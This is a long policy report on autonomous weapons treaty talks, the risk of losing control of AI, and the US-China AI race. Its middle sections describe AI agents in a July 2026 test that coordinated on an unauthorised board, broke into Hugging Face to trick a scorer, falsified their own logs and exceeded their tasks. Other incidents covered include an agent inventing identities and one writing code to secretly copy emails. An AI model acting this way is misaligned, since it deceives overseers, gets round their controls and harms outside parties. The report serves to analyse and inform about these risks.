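The evidence is weaker for weapons that hunt people. In August 2026, UN Geneva's *Autonomous weapon controls* described reports of fully autonomous drones on the battlefield as unconfirmed. In November, experts still saw no evidence of fully autonomous lethal weapons in use, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*. Activists said that armies in some conflicts had already deployed, though not widely, drones able to strike independently, according to the Associated Press story *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on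 AI killer robots* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). Citizen Digital's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* stated as fact that countries were using such weapons.

These accounts are hard to reconcile because a wreck or a video seldom shows whether a person approved the strike. In the best-known case, UN experts on Libya reported in 2021 that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones, used there the year before, could attack without a data link to an operator. But the experts did not establish that any drone had killed someone in that mode.

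In Ukraine, some drones let the pilot choose a target and then steer themselves over the last stretch, where jamming often cuts the radio link. They are not autonomous weapons by the usual definition, since a person chose the target. But a software update could let similar hardware choose targets itself, so an army could switch to autonomous weapons quickly and without outsiders noticing.

Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026) points out that the Israeli army's Lavender and Gospel systems, which suggest people and places in Gaza as targets, aid human decisions and are not autonomous weapons. The Israeli magazine +972 reported in 2024 that officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a name from Lavender before authorising a strike. The army replied that its analysts check each target independently. If +972 is right, a treaty that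 required only human approval would have changed little in Gaza.

Human control does not guarantee restraint either. IBTimes UK noted that Ukrainian civilians have described feeling "hunted" by drones while out shopping, although people still control the AI-assisted weapons used there.

### The two-part proposal

The main talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its members add a separate protocol for each kind of weapon and have agreed on five so far, including ones on mines and incendiary weapons. In 1995 they banned blinding lasers before armies were using them widely, and campaigners want a similar early ban on autonomous weapons.

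Informal talks began in 2014. A formal group of government experts, chaired by India, followed in 2017, according to Hindustan Times' *Rules about LAWS*. The Seattle Times' *Killer robots aren’t science fiction; a push to ban them is growing* reported that by the CCW's December 2021 review conference, most parties wanted some curbs, but that the United States and Russia were among those that did not, and that the meeting produced only a vague statement.

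In October 2023 Guterres and Mirjana Spoljaric, the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), asked states to conclude a binding treaty by 2026. The ICRC's *Joint call by the United Nations Secretary-General* has two parts:

- **Prohibit** autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can predict, and those that target people.
- **Regulate** all the others, with limits on where, when and for how long armies use them, what they may strike and with how much force. People must be able to supervise them and switch them off in time.

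Under this proposal, an army could still send the drone into the valley after tanks, if it kept to the limits and a person could intervene. The army could not change the target type to "armed men". It also could not use software that kept learning during the flight if that meant nobody could foresee what the drone would count as a tank.

Attacks on tanks would kill their crews too. The reason for treating tanks differently from soldiers is that a tank is nearly always a lawful target, whereas a soldier stops being one when he surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight. Software can recognise the shape of a tank much more easily than it can recognise surrender.

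The proposal is narrower than the slogan that killer robots must have no place in the future. Guterres and Spoljaric renewed it in August 2026, warning that the world was close to crossing "a moral red line: the autonomous targeting of humans by machines", according to the ICRC. They did not ask for a blanket ban, ABC News reported in *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*. On 4 September the government experts adopted by consensus a final report that contained elements for a possible agreement but left open whether the agreement would be binding, Prompt Media reported.

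### How the powers voted

The General Assembly cannot impose a weapons treaty, but its votes show governments' positions. The figures for 2023 to 2025 are from the full Assembly. The 2026 figures are from the 29 October vote in the First Committee, where all member states can vote on disarmament texts before they go to the full Assembly.

| Year | For–against–abstaining | United States | Russia | China | India |
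|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 152–4–11 | For | Against | Abstained | Against |
| 2024 | 166–3–15 | For | Against | Abstained | Abstained |
| 2025 | 164–6–7 | Against | Against | Abstained | For |
| 2026 | 163–5–9 | Against | Against | Abstained | Not against |

The totals come from CADE's *UN General Assembly adopts resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* for 2023, Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024), the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* for 2025, and The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*.

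The United States voted for the 2024 resolution, but Human Rights Watch reported that it had vigorously opposed using the resolution to start treaty negotiations. The resolution arranged consultations in New York instead.

India moved from opposition to support, partly because the text came closer to its position. It had long wanted the CCW to handle the subject. According to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), the sponsors of the 2025 resolution did not call for further consultations in New York and asked the CCW's members to complete their work "with a view to future negotiation". In *India’s Explanation of Vote* (2025), India's Permanent Mission to the UN thanked the sponsors for accommodating its concerns.

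The United States reversed its position after Trump returned to office. It may have voted against the 2025 resolution because the text mentioned negotiations, but it also opposed a milder resolution that year that only arranged informal exchanges on military AI. This suggests a change in US policy more than an objection to particular wording.

Russia opposed all four resolutions. According to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Russia's delegate complained in 2023 that the sponsors were undermining the CCW talks. Russia has a reason to prefer the CCW, where members decide by consensus and any one of them can block an agreement.

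China says it would support a binding treaty "when conditions have matured", according to Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French research institute Ifri, quoted in Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*. She called this a calculated ambiguity. In a 2022 paper for the CCW talks, China described the weapons it considered unacceptable as lethal machines that nobody could stop once launched and that evolved by themselves. A ban on weapons that fit this narrow description would hardly affect any army's plans.

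### The November review conference

The CCW's members met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November to decide on a proposal by Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama to start negotiating. The United States had suggested in early October that states spend five years on a non-binding document, while the ICRC and campaigners wanted a one-year deadline, Excélsior reported.

Russia blocked the agenda on the first day by objecting to the participation of observers, including the EU and campaign groups, The Straits Times reported. No other state supported its objection, according to IBTimes UK. Campaigners suspected that Russia wanted to avoid criticism of its alleged use of autonomous weapons in Ukraine.

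The talks ended early on 21 November. Members agreed that a group of government experts would "elaborate" an agreement within two years and recommend whether to make it binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible. She acknowledged that Guterres had wanted a treaty by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity.

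Members agreed for the first time to develop an agreement instead of discussing what one might contain. But they postponed the hardest question, and in 2028 any member will again be able to block binding rules. Supporters of a binding treaty would easily win a majority vote. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Stop Killer Robots counts 130 countries in favour and only about a dozen against.

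They could also negotiate without the others. States frustrated with the CCW did this for the 1997 landmine ban and the 2008 cluster munitions ban. The United States, Russia and China joined neither, but most members of the landmine treaty destroyed their stocks and the trade in mines shrank. The weakness of this route became clear after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, when Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states left the landmine treaty because they wanted mines to defend themselves against Russia, which had never given up its own.

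### Why campaigners want a ban

Many supporters of a ban put the victim's dignity first. The Seattle Times quoted Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic as saying that robots "cannot understand the inherent worth of human life". On this view, nobody should die because of a sensor reading, however accurate. Opponents reply that victims of ordinary shelling get no more consideration, since an artilleryman never sees the people his shell kills. They are right that impersonal killing is older than autonomous weapons. But a soldier who faces another person can put up his hands and hope for mercy, and he would lose that chance against a machine. The argument is therefore stronger for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people than for a ban on all autonomous weapons.

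Accountability is a more practical concern. In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow considered who should answer for a crime by a highly autonomous weapon. He argued that using such weapons would be unethical, because the programmers could not have foreseen everything the weapon would do, the commander did not choose the target, and nobody can meaningfully punish a machine. But a commander who launches a weapon he cannot predict is reckless, and courts could hold him responsible for that. A treaty could help courts do so, because it is much easier to prove that an officer exceeded a two-hour limit than to prove what he expected software to do.

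Campaigners also fear that wars will start more easily and escalate faster. Hindustan Times recalls that in 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged a computer's warning of American missiles to be false. An automated system might have responded before anyone could question the warning. But machines can also make a crisis easier to end. When Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, Trump called off air strikes at the last moment because killing people would not have been proportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. Removing soldiers from danger can reduce the pressure to retaliate as well as the reluctance to fight. Rapid escalation remains a risk, especially if two autonomous forces react to each other before either government understands what has happened.

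These weapons could also spread to armed groups and criminals, as the UN human rights office warned before the conference. They are fairly cheap to build, and shops already sell much of what they need, such as small drones and cameras. Although a treaty would not stop a determined gang, it could stop governments and arms companies from mass-producing reliable versions that end up on the black market. Most armed groups would find it easier to buy a weapon there than to develop one.

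### Why some governments resist a treaty

Existing law already covers autonomous weapons. Armies must tell civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions, whatever weapon they use. It is therefore already illegal to use a drone in a crowded street if it cannot meet those requirements there. But governments disagree about what the general rules require of a machine, as Guterres and Spoljaric pointed out in 2023, and each army judges its own weapons, usually in secret. A treaty could settle questions such as how long a drone may hunt for targets without a person checking on it.

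The argument that armies need these weapons for defence is harder to dismiss. A ship's crew may have only seconds to stop a missile, and a drone that needs an operator's permission to fire is useless once the enemy has jammed its radio. The two-part proposal would allow weapons against missiles, but jamming would remain a problem, because an army that kept to the rules could lose to one that did not. Yet in November Ukraine, which has more reason than most to worry about this, was among the states that supported a protocol or were open to one, according to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua.

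Autonomous weapons might even spare civilians. The roboticist Ronald Arkin argued in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010) that a robot need not shoot first to protect itself and feels no panic or desire for revenge. This could well be true of some future weapons. Whether it is true of a particular one depends heavily on where an army uses it. Suppose that software correctly identifies 95% of fighters and mistakes only 5% of civilians for fighters. In a town with 100 fighters and 9,900 civilians, it would mark 95 fighters and 495 civilians:

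495 ÷ (95 + 495) ≈ 84%

Although the software sounds accurate, about five out of six people on its list would be civilians. In a trench with 95 fighters and 5 civilians, the same software would almost never mark a civilian. Calling a weapon precise therefore means little without limits on place and target, which the two-part proposal would impose. The ICRC's legal adviser Georgia Haines told NPR that current systems also struggle with context and that the risk of misidentification is very high, IBTimes UK reported.

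Verification is the most serious obstacle to a treaty. Inspectors can count missiles, but a drone that needs human approval to attack may look identical to one that does not, and its owner could switch between the two with a software update after an inspection. Governments could require tamper-resistant records of each attack, but few armies would show those to an enemy during a war. States accepted the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 even though it has no inspection system. The Soviet Union secretly violated it by running a huge weapons programme. Most other members complied, but they had little wish to use biological weapons, whereas autonomous drones are attractive to almost any army. A treaty would therefore probably work better at restricting exports and the conduct of law-abiding armies than at restraining a government willing to cheat.

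### American policy and the reported agreement with Xi

The United States does not ban autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, as revised in 2023, required that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also required senior officials to review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. It did not require a person to approve each strike, and an officer who sets an area and a target type has exercised some judgement. In March 2026 the Trump administration said that American policy did not prohibit the "development or employment" of these weapons, Hindustan Times reported. Earlier administrations had held the same position.

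The administration has been less willing to accept limits from others. Early in 2026 Anthropic refused to let the military use its models in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon insisted on being free to use them for any lawful purpose, and labeled the company a supply-chain risk after the two sides failed to agree.

In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. The agreement did not appear in any written statement released after their talks, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). By contrast, when Joe Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, the White House included that commitment in its published account of the meeting.

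Even if it were put in writing, the promise Bessent described would need to define "involved". The commander who sent the drone into the valley was involved, since he chose the place, the time limit and the target type. On that reading, both armies could build every weapon in the table of degrees without breaking the agreement. If "involved" means that a person approves each strike, the agreement would go further than the two-part proposal, and the United States would have to give up some of its existing defensive weapons or change how it uses them.

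Governments can also accept a principle but reject a UN text on it. The United States, Britain and France promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of their nuclear weapons. In December 2025, all three voted against an Assembly resolution demanding human control of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. A private understanding between Trump and Xi could therefore be sincere without bringing either government closer to a treaty.

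## Whether loss of control is a real danger

If Trump is right that the threat from AI is a hoax, common safeguards would take time and money and protect nobody. The main evidence against him is the Hugging Face break-in that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. Hardly anyone disputes that it happened, but people disagree about whether it was an ordinary security failure or an early case of a problem that ordinary security will not fix.

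### The break-in of July 2026

On 8 July OpenAI began a test of how well its AI agents could break into software. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone in a closed-off environment. Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible. Many of the agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat, and in the process came across traces of other agents.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices for six days. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents contacted each other on an unauthorised message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files. One agent acted as coordinator and handed out hundreds of assignments. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, which began on 11 July.

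The reasoning that the agents wrote down as they worked suggested to investigators that they attacked another company mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into passing them on impossible tasks. Stealing an answer key seems to have mattered less, since they had already found a way to produce the answers. But they had concluded that the scorer would also check how they got them. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built that check. Some agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned task and joined in anyway. Agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the records METR evaluated contained small falsifications.

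As far as the published accounts show, nobody at OpenAI deliberately stopped the attack. It subsided after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, and METR does not know why they ended. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems only on 19 July, halted the tests and connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day, according to *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*. The company called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world. It said highly capable agents can now get around technical controls and "take dangerous actions that no human directed" if they lack proper safeguards.

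METR's exact figures are less certain than the general story. The records were so long that its investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read them, and the investigators described those agents as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but METR said nothing important to its conclusions was missing except where noted. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to AI models. It also acknowledged that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in had influenced some of its drafting.

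### Why an agent might cheat

Words such as "motive" and "goal" can make an AI agent sound like a person, but the danger does not depend on agents having a will of their own. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* may well be right that there is little evidence the agents in July acted "of their own volition". In this debate, a goal can simply be a result that a system keeps working towards, trying another route when one is blocked. It is misaligned if it conflicts with what the system's developers or users intended.

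Training can produce a misaligned goal without anyone choosing it. Developers have a model attempt many tasks and reinforce whatever earns a high score. Suppose that a pass earns 1 point, a fail earns nothing, and the scorer catches a fraction *d* of cheats and deducts *c* points for each. On an impossible task, an honest attempt always earns 0, while cheating earns on average:

(1 − *d*) − *dc*

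Cheating therefore raises the expected score whenever *d* is less than 1 ÷ (1 + *c*). If the penalty is 1 point, the scorer has to catch more than half of all cheats to discourage them. If it is 9 points, catching a little over 10% is enough. A heavier penalty helps, but it also increases the benefit of not getting caught, so training may produce a model that cheats less or one that hides its cheating better.

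Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and helped invent a standard method of training AI from human feedback, argues that the second outcome already occurs. In his 2026 lecture series, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, he says that models penalised for cheating sometimes learn to do it more cleverly. OpenAI listed this kind of cheating, which researchers call "reward hacking", among the causes of the July break-in, along with persistence on tasks that seemed impossible.

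### What the Scientific Panel concluded

Before the break-in, the Scientific Panel had warned in its preliminary report of 1 July that there was no scientific guarantee that AI would remain under human control, and noted that some systems had resisted attempts to shut them down, Rudaw reported.

The Panel's brief of 21 September covered the break-in and related activity in OpenAI's training and tests since May. Bengio said researchers had long warned of three conditions that could together lead to loss of control: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. He said all three had occurred in July in a real system rather than a laboratory.

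The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI said the immediate lesson was that OpenAI had overlooked basic cybersecurity and that safeguards were not keeping up with what AI can do. The Panel was more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. A model that makes mistakes out of ignorance will make fewer as it improves. But the Panel explained, in a passage quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, that improving a misaligned model can strengthen the unwanted behaviour because the model gets better at pursuing the wrong objective.

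The Panel did not say how likely catastrophic harm is, and it gave no probability or date for a severe loss of control. It also did not treat this uncertainty as a sign that AI will stay controllable. The phrase "slight but real potential" for catastrophe, which appeared in news reports that week, is the Associated Press's description (carried by Boston 25 News), not an estimate by the Panel.

The options the Panel took from aviation and nuclear power included several layers of protection, so that no single failure is enough to cause an accident. For AI agents, the layers would include limits on the tools they can use, records of their activity, monitoring of their behaviour and a way to cut them off if they become dangerous, the Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao reported.

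Layers work very well if they fail independently. If each of four layers misses one dangerous attempt in ten, only one in 10,000 gets past them all. But if one attempt in 100 exploits a weakness that all four share, about one in 100 gets through, however well each layer stops other attempts. Safeguards failed together at the Fukushima nuclear plant in 2011, when an earthquake cut off outside power and the tsunami that followed flooded most of the backup generators. According to the brief, OpenAI's network isolation, credential handling, monitoring and response also failed together.

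Unlike a tsunami hitting a sea wall, a capable agent may look for gaps in its safeguards, as the agents in July did. Qinghua Lu, a member of the Panel, therefore said that methods from other industries might not be enough as agents become more capable and harder to monitor.

### Careless managers or dangerous agents

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC on 21 September that the company's management, not a group of AI agents, was responsible for the break-in, Lianhe Zaobao reported. He said this supported Trump's idea of an AI czar, who could set a framework and limits for such matters.

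He is right about the blame. OpenAI chose to run the test and decided how to isolate it, and an agent cannot pay damages or go to prison. California has since sued the company over the break-in. *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) similarly criticises the Panel's July report for drawing attention away from the people who design and deploy these systems.

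But the agents could still be dangerous even if OpenAI's managers were to blame, because most software would not have got past even the company's weak barriers. Bessent's point also gives some support to the other side at the UN. If managers at one of the world's leading AI companies neglected basic precautions, there is a good case for having outsiders check.

*The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, from the newsletter named after Narayanan and Kapoor's essay "AI as Normal Technology", takes a position between Bessent's and the Panel's. Many AI safety researchers saw the break-in as a failure of alignment, meaning that training had not given the agents the goals their developers intended, while many security specialists saw negligence. The newsletter argues that known methods would have prevented the break-in, but that they will not be enough for more capable agents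 unless companies invest in better ones and use them. It expresses cautious optimism that companies can do this. This view fits the July evidence best, since it explains why the agents got out without assuming that the next ones will be as easy to contain.

### Other incidents in 2026

Several developers have had similar incidents, so one company's carelessness is not the whole explanation. By late August, METR had collected 44 cases, spread across the leading companies, of agents defying what users wanted, escaping from tests or making up results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. In October, Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026) reported that agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google had breached hundreds of company and government systems that year.

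Three organisations gave details of further incidents:

- **The UK AI Security Institute**, a government body that tests AI models, reported in August that agents had taken unauthorised actions on the internet in 10 of 122 test runs. One invented false identities to get malicious code accepted into a public software project, but the person who maintained the project refused it. After detecting unusual data transfers on 28 July, the institute ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some of their safeguards, and it found no resulting harm.
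- **Anthropic** reported on 9 October that its Claude models had submitted a sensitive form on a real website and worked around restrictions to reach protected data. Several of the cases it described occurred in regular use instead of tests, though the company said the effects were minimal.
- **OpenAI** disclosed on 18 November that an agent had written programs to secretly copy outgoing emails to an unauthorised recipient. The agent never ran them.

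The British and Anthropic cases are in Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, and the OpenAI case is in Hindustan Times' *'Significant loss of control'*.

These cases make it hard to dismiss July as a freak event, though they are fairly reassuring about the harm so far. In Britain, an alert volunteer and a quick response were enough, even with safeguards turned off.

The Korea Times editorial *AI's risks are no reason for panic* (2026) attributed the incidents mainly to poor oversight and engineering, and pointed out that newer models often do better on safety tests than older ones. Those improvements are some evidence that the models are safer, but the agents in July put much of their effort into working out how a test would score them. A good result on a safety test is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, unless the model could not tell it was being tested.

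### From a break-in to a catastrophe

In July hundreds of AI agents cooperated without human direction, broke into a real company and tried to hide some of what they had done. By the Panel's definition, OpenAI lost control of them, because its staff could not reliably stop an attack they did not know about. But the staff could still switch the agents off, and halted the tests when they noticed something wrong.

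Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, divides loss of control into three degrees. Roughly, a "deviation" does no great harm, a "bounded loss of control" does severe harm but people can eventually end it, and a "strict loss of control" is permanent. The July break-in was a deviation, judging by its known harm, while warnings about human extinction concern a strict loss of control.

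Christiano says the break-in followed nearly the same course that an attempted AI takeover would. The main differences were that the agents did not treat people as obstacles and were not aiming for a complete takeover. He thinks a swarm of agents could try to overthrow a government as early as 2027, and might succeed.

Those differences are large. The agents were trying to get a passing score, which required deceiving a computer program, not defeating a government. The usual reply is that people can also prevent an agent from reaching its goal, by correcting it or switching it off, so a sufficiently capable agent would have a reason to stop them, whatever its goal. The argument is plausible, and the agents' attempts to tamper with the scoring support it a little. But it is still a prediction about agents that behave differently from those in July.

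A catastrophe would also require four things to go wrong together: future agents have misaligned goals, developers fail to train those goals away, the agents get past better safeguards, and people react too late. If each has a 50% chance, given that the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all four is about 6%. If each has an 80% chance, it is about 41%. People who disagree only moderately about each step can therefore reach very different estimates of the overall risk.

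Experts disagree widely about the risk. In a December 2024 survey, researchers' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or leave people with almost no power over their future was 10%. A quarter put the chance at 1% or less and a quarter at 25% or more, according to Hanania in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*. Christiano puts the risk of a takeover at about 50% if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can, and hopes they will be more careful.

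Nobody has a tested method for producing such numbers, as the same newsletter argues in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*. Airlines can use past crashes to help estimate the risk of another, but there are no past AI takeovers to count. Policymakers would therefore be unwise to treat 10% as a measurement, or to assume the risk is zero because nobody has measured it.

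### The argument over alarming language

On the day of the Panel's brief, some of its members objected to how others talked about AI. A journalist asked Joelle Barral, a Google DeepMind executive, about Jacob Coxon, the former Anthropic researcher, who had said that people building AI thought it might kill everyone before the end of the decade. Barral said that "investing in fear is not that helpful", according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks*.

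Barral's employer has a commercial interest in a calmer discussion. But Maria Ressa, who does not work for an AI company, similarly complained that people had long talked as if AI would either kill everyone or hardly matter. At the same event, Bengio asked for a rational discussion that separated what scientists know from what they can only "plausibly" extrapolate, which experts still disagree about.

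Two days later he told the Security Council that "the dangers are real and imminent", Arab News reported. He was plainly right if he meant more break-ins like the one in July, since they were already happening, but calling a catastrophe "imminent" would go further than the Panel, which had given no date for one.

Henry Hoffmann, the computer scientist who faulted both Trump and Guterres for distorting the issue, thought everyone should agree that people need adequate control of powerful autonomous systems. He said the interesting debate was over which mechanisms provide that control.

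### What would change minds

The July break-in alone cannot show how dangerous future agents will be. Capable agents behind weak barriers might well get out whether the underlying problem is easy or very hard to fix. Evidence from well-defended systems would be more useful.

People who share Bessent's view should change their minds if agents repeatedly get past safeguards that independent inspectors had judged sound, if a company fixes the known causes of an incident and its agents find another way to do the same thing, or if agents in ordinary use begin to resist being shut down.

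Organisations could look for some of this evidence in drills. Eurasia Review proposes that the people responsible for a system must be able to prevent, interrupt or contain its unauthorised actions in the time available. In a drill, they could order an agent and every process it had started to stop, then check independent records to see whether everything did. If the most capable agents kept failing such drills at careful organisations, it would be hard to blame the failures on careless management.

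Repeated success in such drills should reassure people who share Christiano's view, especially if it continued as the agents became more capable. A steep fall in unauthorised actions should reassure them too. About 8% of runs in the British tests included an unauthorised action. To be 95% confident that the true rate was below one in 1,000, testers would need about 3,000 runs in a row without any. Even at that rate, a company that launched tens of thousands of agents, as OpenAI did in July, could expect dozens of incidents.

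Researchers could offer even better reassurance by finding out how training had produced a misaligned goal and showing that they could remove it, rather than teaching the model to hide it. The Decoder reported that METR wants independent investigators to be able to run the models involved in serious incidents and study their training data, which would help.

The evidence might come too late, however. In *Science and speculation*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) compares science to a court that excludes some good evidence. Science's strict standards help people with different starting beliefs to agree, but they also make it slow. In 1896, Svante Arrhenius first estimated how much carbon dioxide would warm the planet, about 80 years before scientists reached anything like a consensus. Cotra later became one of METR's investigators at OpenAI. Giving her own opinion in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence,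 she called the July break-in a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

If agents became better at hiding what they do, a year without reported incidents could mean either that they were safer or that people had stopped noticing the incidents. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that frontier models are getting harder to oversee.

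## Whether safeguards would cost the United States its lead

Trump told the General Assembly that the United States leads China "by a lot" and treated AI rules as a threat to that lead. David Sacks, his former AI czar, had made the same argument in July, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced a strong model called Kimi K3. Sacks said the United States could not risk slowing AI down with excessive regulation, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. Whether they are right depends on how many months ahead the United States is and how many months a safeguard would delay it.

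### The lead in months

The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI found that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. This gives a simple way to turn a gap of *g* points into time:

months ahead = 12 × *g* ÷ 14

In July 2026 the best American model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 162.48 points and Kimi K3 scored 157.33. The gap of 5.15 points corresponded to a lead of about 4.4 months. Release dates show the same lead, since OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, the first model to beat K3's score, came out 19 weeks before K3. But the scores are uncertain, and using the ends of Epoch's 90% ranges, the lead could have been anything from zero to about nine months.

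American models then pulled ahead. In November Epoch reported a score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, nearly 17 points above K3. Under the formula, that is a 14-month lead. However, the best score had risen 11.5 points in the five months since Fable 5, about twice the earlier pace. At that pace, a 17-point gain takes only about seven months. The comparison with K3 probably also overstates the gap, because Moonshot had released a newer model, Kimi K3.1 Pro.

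Most other estimates fall in the same range:

- Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average since 2023, and never by less than four or more than 14, Epoch AI found in an analysis of models up to December 2025.
- The UK AI Security Institute tested open Chinese models on 70 narrow hacking skills. They matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025, according to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*.
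- The US government's own testers put DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April, about eight months behind, The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reported.
- Amodei puts the gap at six to 12 months, according to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.
- Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* put it at up to nine months in late November. On an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, Fable 5.2 then scored 65 and Kimi K3.1 Pro 47.

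Some well-known figures make the lead look much smaller, but a small percentage gap can still mean a long delay. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index called the gap "effectively closed" because Anthropic's best model led by only 2.7% in March, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*. In October, Bloomberg Intelligence found a gap of 3% on LiveBench, a set of test questions on which DeepSeek's model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's 83.4, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. When the leaders already get most of the marks on a test, even a much better model can gain only a few points.

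A fair estimate of the lead in late 2026 is therefore six to nine months. The gap between the companies' unreleased models could be different, since these figures mostly compare released ones. Anthropic, for example, held back its Mythos model from February to June.

### Computing power, chips and money

The United States has a larger lead in the resources used to build models. The UN scientists' figures for the largest AI supercomputers give a ratio of five to one in its favor. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a November 2025 blog essay, estimated that the American advantage in total computing power was ten to one and was worth one or two years of progress.

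Individual chips differ even more. Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT can do 2 quadrillion low-precision calculations a second, while Nvidia's Rubin R200 can do 50 quadrillion when running a model, according to Tom's Hardware. Rubin's memory moves data only about five times as fast, so its advantage is smaller on tasks where the chip spends much of its time waiting for data. Chinese companies could compensate by using many more chips if they could get enough of them.

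Business Today reported that private investment in American AI reached $285.9 billion in 2025, more than 20 times the disclosed Chinese figure. The true ratio is probably lower because China also spends through state-backed funds.

China does have advantages, such as generating about twice as much electricity as the United States. But Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* points out that power is of little use without chips to run on it. It also cites research that found that, of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.

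A few weeks of testing would hardly affect any of this, since a company can use its chips for other work while evaluators examine a finished model. Export controls probably matter more. The Chinese developer Zhipu reportedly postponed releases after Washington made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips abroad. Chhabra (2025) told the Senate on Anthropic's behalf that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Anthropic has a commercial interest in keeping chips from its Chinese competitors, but the hardware figures support the claim.

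Amodei wants tighter controls on chips and slower development in the United States. According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he thinks the American lead over China is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. Qian doubts that Washington will ever consider the lead large enough. People there wanted a bigger lead before slowing down, but none could say how big it had to be. Without a threshold, the same argument can be used against safeguards however large the lead becomes.

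### What testing costs

OpenAI spent more than six months testing GPT-4 and making it safer before releasing it in March 2023. Epoch AI found that the model still led its index for about a year afterwards. No later model has led for much more than three months, so a company that waited six months in 2026 would probably lose the lead to an American competitor. By 2025, outside evaluators such as METR typically had about three or four weeks with a new OpenAI model before its release.

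The longest recent delay was Anthropic's four-month hold on Mythos, which Amodei wrote had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had also postponed the start of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. Tech Trenches objects that outsiders can't check this delay because they never saw the original date. That is a fair reason not to treat the delay as proof of sacrifice, but Anthropic had disclosed a delay of more than a month in its share filing, where a false statement carries legal risk.

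The tests are cheap by the industry's standards. Even METR's investigation at OpenAI needed only about $400,000 worth of access to AI models. The UK AI Security Institute has a budget of about £66 million a year. Anthropic is moving more than 100 extra employees to safety work. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that the company raised $81 billion when it went public in November. If each of those employees costs $1 million a year, the move would cost about $100 million a year, or about 0.1% of that sum.

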